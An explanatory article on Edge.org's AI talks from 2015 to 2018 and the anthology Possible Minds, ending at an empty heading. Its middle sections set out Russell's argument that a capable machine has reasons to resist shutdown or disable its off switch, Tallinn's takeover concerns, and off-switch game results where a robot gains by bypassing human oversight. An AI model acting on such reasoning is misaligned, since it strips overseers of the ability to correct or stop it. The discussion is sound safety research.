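# Edge.org's conversations on AI, 2015 to 2018, and the anthology Possible Minds

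## How Edge came to reread Norbert Wiener

*Possible Minds* is an anthology of twenty-five essays on artificial intelligence (AI), which Penguin Press published in February 2019. Its editor, the New York literary agent John Brockman, also founded Edge.org (Edge), a website and salon for talks, interviews and written exchanges by scientists and other thinkers. The book grew out of about three years of dinners, filmed talks and private meetings. Its common starting point was *The Human Use of Human Beings*, in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1950 about what automatic machines could do to society. The contributors drew very different lessons from Wiener. Some feared that highly capable machines would pursue the wrong ends, some thought the machines of the day lacked most of what makes a mind intelligent, and some worried mainly about the companies and governments that would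 own the machines.

Edge began as the "Reality Club," which Brockman ran in pubs, lofts, museums and living rooms from 1981 until he moved it to the web in 1996, as the German journalist Andrian Kreye recounts in an article collected in Edge's *Special Events* (2019). Brockman's day job was selling books for scientists such as Daniel Kahneman and Richard Dawkins, so he never lacked prominent guests. The founders of Google and Amazon came to his dinners while their companies were still young. Edge's motto is to find the most sophisticated minds, put them in a room together and let them question each other.

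An Edge talk is usually one person speaking at length. Talks run from under half an hour to more than an hour and a half, and Edge posts the video and a transcript. Some draw replies under the old Reality Club name. Four people responded to a 2017 talk by the philosopher David Chalmers, for example. Speakers have room to lay out an idea properly, but nobody has to answer the previous speaker, which is a drawback when the subject is a dispute.

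Until 2018 Brockman also asked everyone on his list one question a year. In 2015 he asked "What do you think about machines that think?", and his prompt mentioned both Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race and the possibility that AIs might want civil rights. Nearly 200 people answered. In its digest *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, picked out 32 answers by computer scientists and software engineers, and even they were split. The roboticist Rodney Brooks compared fears of runaway AI to seeing a better car engine and expecting warp drive. Thomas Dietterich took the possibility of an "intelligence explosion" seriously, but he thought the danger lay in a system giving its own offspring autonomy and resources, which engineers could limit. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan worried that people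 were already handing decisions to machines that weren't intelligent enough to make them and whose workings nobody understood.

### Wiener, cybernetics and feedback

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was a child prodigy who earned a doctorate at Harvard at eighteen and spent most of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). During the Second World War he worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, which meant predicting where a pilot would be by the time the shell arrived. This work led to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener took the name from the Greek word for steersman and set out the subject in *Cybernetics* (1948).

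The central idea is feedback, which means measuring the result of an action and using the measurement to adjust the next one. Chris Anderson, a drone maker and former editor of *Wired*, explained it simply in a talk listed in Edge's *Technology*. A heater on a timer is an open loop because it runs without measuring the result. Adding a thermostat makes it a closed loop, because the thermostat measures the temperature and adjusts the heating.

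Anderson added that closed loops quickly settle at the best conditions, but this is true only if the correction is the right size. Suppose a controller measures the gap between a room's temperature and the target, and corrects by *k* times that gap. The remaining gap is (1 − *k*) times the old one. With *k* = 0.5, a room 5 degrees too cold is 2.5 degrees too cold after one round and 1.25 after two. With *k* = 2.5, the same room becomes 7.5 degrees too hot, then 11.25 degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing. Wiener was very interested in this kind of failure, which he saw both in badly tuned guns and in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing past a glass they are reaching for. Cybernetics was attractive because it could describe both the gun and the hand in the same way.

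*The Human Use of Human Beings* applied the idea to society. Wiener argued that a society holds together through its messages, and that more and more of these would pass between people and machines or between machines. Machines with feedback could take over factory work. Because they would compete with workers much as slaves do, he expected severe unemployment if owners thought only of their own profit. The title refers to a moral complaint. Wiener thought that giving a man a factory task that uses almost none of his brain degrades him nearly as much as chaining him to an oar. He also discussed a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing, and feared the machine less than the people who might use it to control everyone else.

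The first edition, from 1950, sold very well. In 1954 Wiener published a milder one without the original last chapter, "Voices of Rigidity". By rigidity he meant the opposite of learning. People have an advantage over ants, whose behaviour is mostly fixed, because they can change with experience, and an institution that forbids change gives up that advantage. The historian of science George Dyson, whom Brockman quotes at length in his introduction to *Possible Minds*, lists Marxists, Jesuits, the FBI and the financiers of American capitalism among the targets of the 1950 text. Wiener wrote that "we must cease to kiss the whip that lashes us", and he compared the heads of great laboratories to bishops prone to pride and lust for power.

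In Brockman's rather partisan account, few people listened to Wiener because his peers pressed him to soften the book, colleagues such as John von Neumann and Claude Shannon wanted to commercialise the new technology, and John McCarthy, who disliked Wiener, coined the term "artificial intelligence" to avoid using the word "cybernetics". Dyson's explanation, in the same introduction, is that Wiener finished the manuscript in the autumn of 1949, when the hydrogen bomb looked like a much larger threat than any computer. Both explanations can be partly true, but only Brockman's makes Wiener a dissident whom an industry had reason to forget, and Brockman wanted such a figure for his project. Wiener kept writing about machines until his death, and in 1960 he gave the warning about their purposes that AI researchers now quote most.

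### From a London dinner to a book

Brockman had owned *Cybernetics* since the 1960s, when the composer John Cage gave him a copy at a dinner. In 1965 some of Wiener's former colleagues invited Brockman to bring a group of artists to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he saw his first computer. By the 1980s he was bored with AI. He told an audience in Brooklyn that AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, had revived his interest (Brockman, 2019, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*).

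In April 2016 Brockman arranged a dinner in London so that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, could talk with the physicist David Deutsch. The other guests included the novelist Ian McEwan, the musician Brian Eno and the film-maker Terry Gilliam. That spring Brockman also opened his first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which had sat unread beside *Cybernetics*, and was shocked at how well it described the present. In September he gathered a group in Washington, Connecticut, that included the computer designer W. Daniel Hillis, the historian of science Peter Galison and the physicists Seth Lloyd and Neil Gershenfeld. Gershenfeld said that Wiener's worries were all returning and that the group should do Wiener a favour and rewrite his book. Brockman dates the idea of the anthology to that remark.

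Meanwhile Edge was publishing talks on AI and related subjects, many of them by people who would later write for the book:

- 1 March 2016: Stephen Wolfram (2016), in *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, asked where a thinking machine's goals would come from.
- 24 October 2016: Judea Pearl explained Bayesian networks, programs that revise their probabilities as evidence comes in.
- 1 December 2016: the writer Brian Christian asked how to put fairness into numbers.
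- 24 January 2017: David Chalmers described devices that become extensions of the mind.
- 7 February 2017: Stuart Russell defined intelligence for machines with limited speed and memory.
- 7 March 2017: Chris Anderson gave his account of feedback.
- 30 October 2017: Alex Pentland (2017), in *The Human Strategy*, treated a human society as a kind of learning network.

More dinners followed in New York, London and Cambridge. On 8 and 9 September 2018, Brockman held the Possible Minds Conference at Winvian Farms in Morris, Connecticut. Edge lists ten talks for the Saturday and five for the Sunday. According to Lloyd, the conference was modeled on the Macy Conferences of the 1940s and 1950s, where mathematicians, engineers, psychologists and anthropologists worked out cybernetics together. Eleven of the fifteen speakers also contributed to the book. The other four were McEwan, Chalmers, the physicist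 Freeman Dyson and the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

The conference took place before *Possible Minds* appeared in February 2019, but the talks came out afterwards, so they are easily mistaken for second thoughts about the essays. Wolfram's *Mining the Computational Universe* (2019), his talk from Morris, went up on 30 May. Edge's *Special Events* listing dates George Dyson's talk to 14 August, Galison's to 21 August, Hillis's to 4 September and Lloyd's to 28 October. The complete set, with more than ten hours of recordings and a 77,500-word transcript, followed over the Thanksgiving weekend as *The Possible Minds Conference*, with an editor's note that presents it as an update following on from the book. The collection also has short statements from five people who were absent, among them Kahneman, who was puzzled to hear so much about what AI "cannot do" when the new AI was less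 than ten years old.

Brockman also held public events for the book. On 25 February 2019 he interviewed Brooks, Russell and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik at the SFJAZZ Center in San Francisco, in a seminar recorded as Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019). On 9 March more than 1,200 people came to Pioneer Works, an arts centre in Brooklyn, to hear Chalmers and his fellow philosopher Daniel Dennett discuss superintelligence, a system much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Pioneer Works' *On Possible Minds* gave the question as "Is Superintelligence Impossible?", but Dennett began by saying that he disagreed with almost nothing Chalmers had just said. Other events included one at London City Hall and an evening of five-minute talks at the Brattle Theatre in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The anthropologist Mary Catherine Bateson, whose parents Margaret Mead and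 Gregory Bateson had attended the Macy Conferences, opened the Brattle evening with a plea to revive systems theory.

Kreye, who edited the arts pages of the Munich daily *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, was a guest at the dinner afterwards. From 15 March to 23 September 2019, the paper ran a series on AI that included adaptations of eleven of the essays. Kreye also invited German and other European writers and scientists to respond, and the series won him a Theodor Wolff Prize, a German journalism award.

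### Contributors, reception and funding

The contributors to Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019) fall roughly into these groups, though several of them could sit in more than one:

| Field | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Computer science and engineering | Rodney Brooks, Anca Dragan, W. Daniel Hillis, Judea Pearl, Alex Pentland, Stuart Russell, Stephen Wolfram |
| Physics | David Deutsch, Neil Gershenfeld, Seth Lloyd, Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek |
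| Psychology | Alison Gopnik, Tom Griffiths, Steven Pinker |
| History of science | George Dyson, Peter Galison, David Kaiser |
| Biology | George Church, Venki Ramakrishnan |
| Art history and curating | Caroline Jones, Hans Ulrich Obrist |
| Business and investment | Chris Anderson, Jaan Tallinn |
| Philosophy | Daniel Dennett |

Brockman said that he wanted to challenge "the prevailing digital AI narrative". He thought AI was too big to see from one angle, so he would set leading members of the mainstream beside the dissidents and let each speak in their own voice. The book includes the dissidents but fewer members of the mainstream than he suggests, at least if that means the people who were then building the largest systems by deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data. Hassabis came to the first dinner, but neither he nor any other DeepMind researcher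 wrote an essay. The book is therefore a better guide to what thoughtful outsiders and AI veterans believed in 2018 than to what the people building those systems believed. Not all the contributors admired Wiener. Lloyd called his essay "Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever", and Kaiser thought many of Wiener's central arguments were closer to the nineteenth century than to the twenty-first.

Reviewers in the general press were friendly, judging by the extracts Edge chose for its page on the book. *Kirkus* recommended it as an introduction, *Foreign Affairs* liked its humility about the human mind, and *Publishers Weekly* said the authors agreed that the main question was what dangers AI might present, but disagreed on the answers. The philosopher Evan Selinger was more critical.

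In 2019 BuzzFeed News reported from tax filings that the Edge Foundation received almost $857,000 from 2001 to 2017, of which $638,000 came from foundations associated with the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Their last recorded gift was $30,000 in 2015. Jessica Kutz (2026), writing for the news site The 19th, reported on emails from 2018 in which Epstein, whom she describes as Brockman's biggest funder, objected to two women on the guest list for a Connecticut retreat connected with a book on AI. Neither report establishes whether any of Epstein's money reached the Possible Minds project. The filings end in 2017, the year before the Morris conference, and Kutz does not say who paid for the retreat.

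## Whether a machine could pursue the wrong purpose

In the late 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned checkers by playing against itself and became better at the game than he was. Norbert Wiener cited such programs against the view that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in. Wiener (1960) reported in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that checkers machines needed only 10 to 20 hours of play to beat their programmers.

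Wiener thought people could understand such machines, but he worried that they might do so too late, because the machines work so much faster than people do. In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine learns from war games how to fight a nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country. Wiener also retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

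Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere, they had better check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". People who quote the warning often leave out the condition about speed. Wiener feared machines that people would be too slow to stop. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, added the idea that a machine might have a reason to prevent people from stopping it, which Wiener had not suggested.

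### Russell's argument

Russell's Edge talk of February 2017 was mostly about how to define intelligence, but he turned to the control problem (how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves) towards the end. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, rejected the film version of the danger, in which machines become conscious and evil and start to hate us. His own version needs no hatred. Put together from the talk, his chapter in *Possible Minds* and his technical work, it runs as follows:

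1. People cannot write down everything they care about as an objective.
2. A capable machine pursues the objective it has, even where this differs from what its makers meant.
3. Almost any objective is easier to achieve if the machine stays switched on.
4. A capable machine with a wrong objective therefore has a reason to resist correction.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, an earlier comment on Edge, Russell (2014) explained why leaving something out of an objective is often harmful. If an objective covers only some of the things a machine can change, the machine will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a hospital has ten nurses to divide between surgery and aftercare, and a program scores each plan by the number of operations. The highest-scoring plan puts all ten nurses in surgery, because the score doesn't count aftercare and every nurse assigned there reduces the number of operations.

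A more capable machine can go further in pursuing the wrong purpose. In his talk, Russell cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that would convert the whole planet into a computer because its only task is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. The third step is Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Even without a survival instinct, a coffee-fetching robot can calculate that it will fail if somebody switches it off. In the summary of Russell's chapter that Brockman printed, a superintelligent machine's motivation to preserve itself for the sake of its objectives "may be insuperable".

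That last claim is stronger than the four steps support. They show that such a machine would have a reason to resist, but not that it could, or that nothing else in its objective would outweigh that reason. They also apply only to a machine that can plan ahead and foresee its own shutdown, which a thermostat can't do.

Russell uses two comparisons that are easy to confuse. In the first, he asks the listener to imagine being a gorilla and to consider whether its ancestors should have produced humans. This shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one even if nobody bears it ill will. But gorillas did not design humans, as Russell pointed out, so the comparison doesn't explain why designers would fail. The second comparison, to King Midas, does. Midas chose his own wish and got exactly what he asked for, but his food turned to gold too. Most objections to Russell's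 argument are stronger against the gorilla comparison than against the Midas one.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes that we stop giving machines a fixed objective. A machine should instead aim at whatever people want, start out unsure what that is, and treat people's behaviour as evidence about it. Russell told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technology, that even a direct request is only evidence. A robot designed this way would have guessed that Midas wanted only a few golden objects of his choice and warned him about his wish.

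*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, expressed the idea mathematically. A robot is considering an action but does not know its value to a human. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch it off. The robot and the human always receive the same payoff.

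Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 in either case | 0 |
| Let a faultless human decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting beats acting by 4, which is the expected harm that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The off switch is valuable to the robot because the human's choice is evidence about whether the action is good.

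Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *p* and a bad one with probability *p*. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *p*) − 0.4 × 10 × *p*, or 6 − 10*p*. At *p* = 0.4 this equals 2, the value of acting at once. If *p* is higher, the robot does better to bypass the switch.

The figure of 0.4 matches the robot's probability that the action is bad. This is because, when gains and losses are equal, as here, waiting is better only if the human errs less often than the robot expects to be wrong. A robot that is 90 per cent sure of its plan will defer to a human who errs up to one time in ten, and one that is 99 per cent sure will accept only one error in a hundred. So the more confident the robot is, the less willing it is to defer. Sometimes this is what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the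 example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But by the same reasoning, a very confident machine would not defer to adults either, even if its confidence was mistaken.

A robot that knows nothing about what people want cannot choose a useful plan to propose, so making the machine as unsure as possible does not solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from, which is discouraging if the aim is to control machines that can do almost anything. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result for a robot that estimates the human's wishes from what the human communicates. If the human is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if its estimate includes some uncertainty.

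The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, again with Russell as a co-author, dropped this assumption and found that a robot can do better by not always deferring, even to a perfectly rational human. In their example an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

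| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, so the assistant still serves the human when it skips the question. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the human more information, or the assistant less, made the assistant defer less often. The human can safely make the decision if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, but a limited channel between them can make matters worse.

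The most important assumption in all these models is that the robot's payoff is the same as the human's. If a builder got that wrong, the robot would be uncertain about the wrong thing. Nobody has shown how to build the assumption into a large learning system, so the game is better evidence that a machine could have a reason to accept correction than that anyone can build such a machine.

### Why the machine needs a model of people

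Two other contributors to *Possible Minds* worked on how a machine could find out what people want. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-author of the off-switch paper, argued in her chapter that people "will have to formally enter the AI problem definition somewhere". The paper's game shows what goes wrong if people are left out. Suppose the robot treats the human as part of its environment, like lightning that may or may not strike the switch. It then learns nothing from waiting about whether the action is good, and has no positive reason to wait. The robot gains from deferring only if it understands that the human presses the switch because the action is bad.

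The psychologist Tom Griffiths argued that to infer well what people want, a machine needs a good generative model of their behaviour. Such a model predicts people's actions from their wants, which lets the machine infer their wants from their actions. If the human presses the switch in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the robot's conclusion depends on how often it believes people err. If it believes they err one time in ten, the probability that the action was bad rises from 0.4 to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86. If it believes they err four times in ten, the probability rises only to 0.5.

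The off-switch paper conveniently assumes that people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. Under its model of human error, a person who wrongly blocks an action worth 10 about 27 per cent of the time would block one worth 50 less than 1 per cent of the time. This suits small choices, such as between two brands of coffee, but people may judge worst when a decision is large and unfamiliar. In that case, a machine using the paper's model would trust them too much, and one that detected the problem would have a reason to overrule them.

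A deeper objection is that people's wants may not fit such a model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, and that some values may not be measurable on a common scale. Someone torn between a career abroad and an ailing parent may have no underlying number for how much they value each option. Russell has raised the related difficulty that a machine's actions change what people want. A machine that finds it hard to satisfy our preferences could try to replace them with ones that are easier to satisfy.

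### Tallinn, Tegmark and planning ahead

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped develop Skype, makes the book's most alarming claim, that continued progress in AI could set off "a runaway process that will likely kill everyone". Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* reports that he was funding 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety, in the hope that one of them might work. But the podcast Manifold also lists two AI developers, DeepMind and Anthropic, among his early investments.

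Tallinn gave his reasons more calmly in "Existential Risk", a talk that Edge published. He argued that technology usually turns out well because the market rewards products that people like and developers fix each version's faults in the next. This feedback may fail when a technology is developed for the military, or when it becomes so powerful that its first serious fault is a catastrophe. An AI system could also interfere with the feedback, because once it understands its makers well enough to discover that it has an off switch, it has a reason to disable the switch.

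In an interview with the magazine Palladium, ‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’ (2019), Tallinn added that a dangerous system need not be AGI, a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. It would need only the abilities required to take over. He wanted governments to prepare to regulate large concentrations of computing power, because satellites can detect data centres and their energy use, while algorithms are hard to monitor. He was not calling for immediate regulation.

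These are good reasons to study the problem before it arises, but they do not justify the word "likely". To justify it, Tallinn would have to show that the warning signs would probably be missing or ignored, that the machine's resistance would probably succeed, and that its objective would probably leave no room for people. Russell, who accepts much of the same reasoning, said in 2020 that he did not find human extinction from superintelligent AI particularly plausible, because people would probably get early warnings and either solve the problem or restrict the technology.

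The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, concluded more modestly in his chapter that people should study how AI could fail in order to make it succeed. Tallinn's favourite precedent illustrates this approach. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether the explosion could set off a runaway process that burned up the atmosphere. They did not need to think this likely to find it worth checking, and they wrote up the answer in a report called LA-602.

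Russell admitted in his Edge talk that planning can come too early. He imagined a health and safety officer telling the people who had just discovered fire to put it out because it might cause global warming. But it would have made sense to invest in wind and solar power a century or so ago, when scientists already knew that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. It is hard to tell which of these two stages AI has reached.

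### Pinker's reply and Russell's answers

The psychologist Steven Pinker thought the whole worry was mistaken. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter for the book, he first distinguished intelligence from motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, not the goal itself. Humans combine intelligence with a taste for dominating rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. An engineered system has no such history, so Pinker saw no reason to expect it to seek power.

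Pinker also doubted that intelligence is a single substance that a machine could have in unlimited amounts. He described it as a collection of gadgets, each with knowledge of some domain. A machine must gather much of this knowledge by interacting with the world, which it can do only as fast as events unfold, and it would need human help to build its own processors and power supply. Pinker added that AI at the time could handle only narrow, well-defined problems that needed no abstract or step-by-step reasoning. That claim is now out of date, since a single AI model can write software, prove theorems and discuss a novel, but the rest of the chapter does not depend on it.

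Pinker's best-known argument is that stories about misdirected machines refute themselves. They require engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it, and an AI that can work out how to rewire human brains but not what its instructions mean. He wrote that intelligence consists of balancing conflicting goals and interpreting what someone meant, so these abilities are not extras that an engineer might forget to install. Engineers also test what they build, and deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the early twentieth century because societies learned from accidents and changed their rules and designs.

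The two men debated this on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Pinker attacked the idea that an intelligent system must protect itself. He pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it in a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings. Neither example weakens Russell's argument much. An iPhone does not make plans, and the bee gives up its life because this serves the colony, just as Russell's coffee robot would sacrifice itself if that got the coffee delivered. Russell claims that a planning machine will protect itself when survival helps with its task, which it usually does.

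Russell replied that nobody serious in the field thinks the danger comes from a will to dominate, and that it doesn't depend on giving a machine a single silly goal. However many goals a machine has, they amount to one ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will leave things out. No list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset to find it orange with pink stripes. Pinker kept returning to machines with one goal, and Russell had the stronger argument on this point.

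Pinker's own premise, that intelligence does not supply goals, weakens the argument about misunderstood instructions. If the premise is right, a machine could understand what its makers meant and still pursue what they actually built into it, just as a tax adviser may understand what Parliament intended and still look for the loophole. Russell complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean a machine that always behaves as we would wish. Pinker could reply that engineers will build machines whose goal is to do what people mean. But that is very close to Russell's own proposal, which Russell thinks requires a change in how the field works. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) still described the optimisation of a fixed, known objective as AI's "standard model", and said that it would become less and less workable in real applications.

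Russell gave the example of Intel's Pentium chip, which had an error in its arithmetic circuits that Intel's extensive tests missed. Testing a powerful AI is much harder, because engineers must check its effects on the world as well as its internal workings. Russell also compared people who warn about AI risks to nuclear engineers, who make reactors safer by describing how they could fail and are not accused of opposing electricity.

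Pinker conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. He still objected to the word "existential" and argued that worrying about AI leads clever people to neglect climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. If a tiny chance of extinction justifies any expense, he said, we should also take precautions against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell answered that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, somebody ought to ask whether it was a good idea. Pinker is right that a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss can justify almost anything. But Russell's case does not rest on that calculation, because he describes a specific fault in how engineers design AI systems.

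The best real example in their exchange came from social media. Russell recalled telling Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, that the company had trained its systems to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing this years before because it was the wrong objective. This supports Russell's claim that competent engineers can put a wrong objective into a system that affects billions of people. It also supports Pinker, because Facebook noticed the mistake and changed the objective. But the recommendation system could not stop its owners from changing it, so their success is weak evidence that people could correct a machine able to stop them.

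## What intelligence is, and what learning machines lack

In his 2017 Edge talk, Stuart Russell based his argument about capable machines on a definition of intelligence as the ability to act successfully, which means choosing actions likely to achieve one's objectives. Early AI researchers wanted machines to find plans that were certain to work, but no plan is certain to work in the real world, and some goals are not worth the risk of dying to reach them. Economists have a better definition, under which an action is rational if it has the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities.

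Russell rejected this as a basis for AI because no machine can calculate it, even in chess. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 80 turns, so there are roughly 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³, possible games. And chess is easy compared with the real world, because its rules are known and nothing on the board is hidden.

Russell's solution was to judge the program instead of the single action. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must do as well as or better than all the rest. He calls this program bounded optimal. In symbols, the best program *b* is:

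*b* = argmax over *p* ∈ *P*(*M*) of Σₑ Pr(*e*) × *V*(*p*, *M*, *e*)

Here *M* is the machine and *P*(*M*) is the set of programs it can run. Each *e* is an environment the machine may have to work in, and Pr(*e*) is the probability of meeting it. *V*(*p*, *M*, *e*) is the value of running program *p* on *M* in environment *e*. The sign Σₑ adds these values over all environments, and "argmax" picks the program with the highest total.

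Slowness lowers *V*, because the world keeps changing while the machine computes. Suppose one chess program looks four moves ahead, always moves in time and wins 60 per cent of its games. Another looks eight moves ahead and wins 90 per cent of the games it finishes, but it runs out of time and loses in half its games. It therefore wins only 45 per cent overall, so the shallower program is better on this machine. The deeper program would be better on a machine fast enough to finish every game.

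A good program must therefore select which possibilities to examine. People do this without effort. A chess player considers perhaps a few dozen lines of play and doesn't plan how to win if the opponent blunders. Russell got good results from programs that ran whichever calculation seemed likely to improve the decision fastest. He added that some famous errors in human judgement may be what a well-designed program would produce on human hardware.

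The definition guarantees that a best program exists, but it doesn't help anyone find it. It also doesn't specify what the program would contain, which is what the contributors to *Possible Minds* disagreed about.

### Kahneman's objection

Several contributors named something they thought intelligence requires and the learning machines of the day lacked. Daniel Kahneman objected, in a statement Edge published with the conference talks, that claims about what AI "cannot do" are trivial as descriptions of the present and "undefended" as forecasts for the next 30 years or so. His teacher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had said in the 1950s that computers would never understand language, and immediately explained that by "never" he meant at least 50 years.

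Kahneman also reminded the debunkers about the perceptron, an artificial neuron that fires when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Two brilliant people, he said, had brought on the "AI winter", a collapse of interest in the field, by proving that there were things a single layer of perceptrons could not do. For example, a perceptron cannot be made to fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on and not otherwise. If the weights are *u* and *v* and the threshold is *t*, the perceptron must not fire when both inputs are off, so *t* is at least 0. It must fire for either input alone, so *u* and *v* are each greater than *t*. But then *u* + *v* is also greater than *t*, so the perceptron fires when both are on. The proof is correct, but a network with a second layer can do this.

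AI has since changed enough to test the claims. As of late 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Any claim that learning machines could not do these things was wrong. Kahneman's objection does not apply to claims about what kind of thing a machine is, though, and performance may never settle those. He was also a little unfair to the contributors who had a real argument about the future. Judea Pearl had the best one.

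### Pearl's three levels

Pearl (2016), in *Engines of Evidence*, told Edge that nobody can draw conclusions about cause and effect from statistical data alone. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning*, sorted questions into three levels, which a drug can illustrate:

- Association: how often do patients who took the drug recover?
- Intervention: how many patients would recover if doctors gave it to everyone?
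- Counterfactuals: would this patient, who took the drug and did not recover, have recovered without it?

To answer a question at one level, you need information from that level or a higher one. Pearl thought that learning machines had information only from the lowest level. Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) quoted him as saying that deep learning's achievements "amount to just curve fitting".

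Suppose a hospital has these records:

| Cases | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

The drug helps in both mild and severe cases, but it looks harmful overall because doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients. Mild and severe cases each make up half of all patients. Weighting the recovery rates by these shares gives 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65 per cent if doctors treat everyone, and 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 per cent if they treat no one. So the drug raises the recovery rate by 10 points.

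This calculation assumes that the illness was mild or severe before treatment. Suppose instead that doctors gave the drug at random and recorded severity a week later. Then the drug itself made many cases severe, the right comparison is between the totals, and the drug lowers the recovery rate by 20 points. The table is the same in both scenarios, so a machine could learn every number in it perfectly and still be unable to determine whether to recommend the drug.

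Even an experiment doesn't answer the counterfactual question. If 40 per cent of severe cases recover with the drug and 30 per cent without it, the drug may save one patient in ten and harm nobody. Or it may save four in ten and prevent another three in ten from recovering.

By 2023 Pearl no longer thought that his argument limited AI in the way he had supposed. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), an interview with his co-author, he described asking ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two riflemen on a captain's signal would have lived if one of them had held his fire. ChatGPT first remarked that it is dangerous to shoot people, but after some prompting it correctly explained that the other rifleman's shot would have killed him anyway. Pearl concluded that the restrictions "do not hold anymore", because the data is now text, and text contains what people have already learned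 about causes. His proof is still sound, as is the earlier one about the perceptron, but in both cases researchers stopped building the kind of machine the proof covered.

Pearl still had some reservations. He told Mackenzie that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need to be prompted again to solve a problem about inoculations with the same structure. He placed machines that learn from the results of their own actions at "level one and three-fourths" because they could not predict the effect of a move they had never tried or of two moves together. In *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, he called language models' output a "salad of rumors".

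These reservations look weaker now. An AI system that repairs a program changes a line, runs the program again and works out whether the crash would have happened without the change. This involves intervention and counterfactual reasoning, and in a day's programming the system does it many times, in code it has never seen. So it isn't limited to association, whether or not it has a causal model "of its own." But like a person, it still can't tell from the hospital's table alone whether the drug works.

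### Gopnik's four-year-olds

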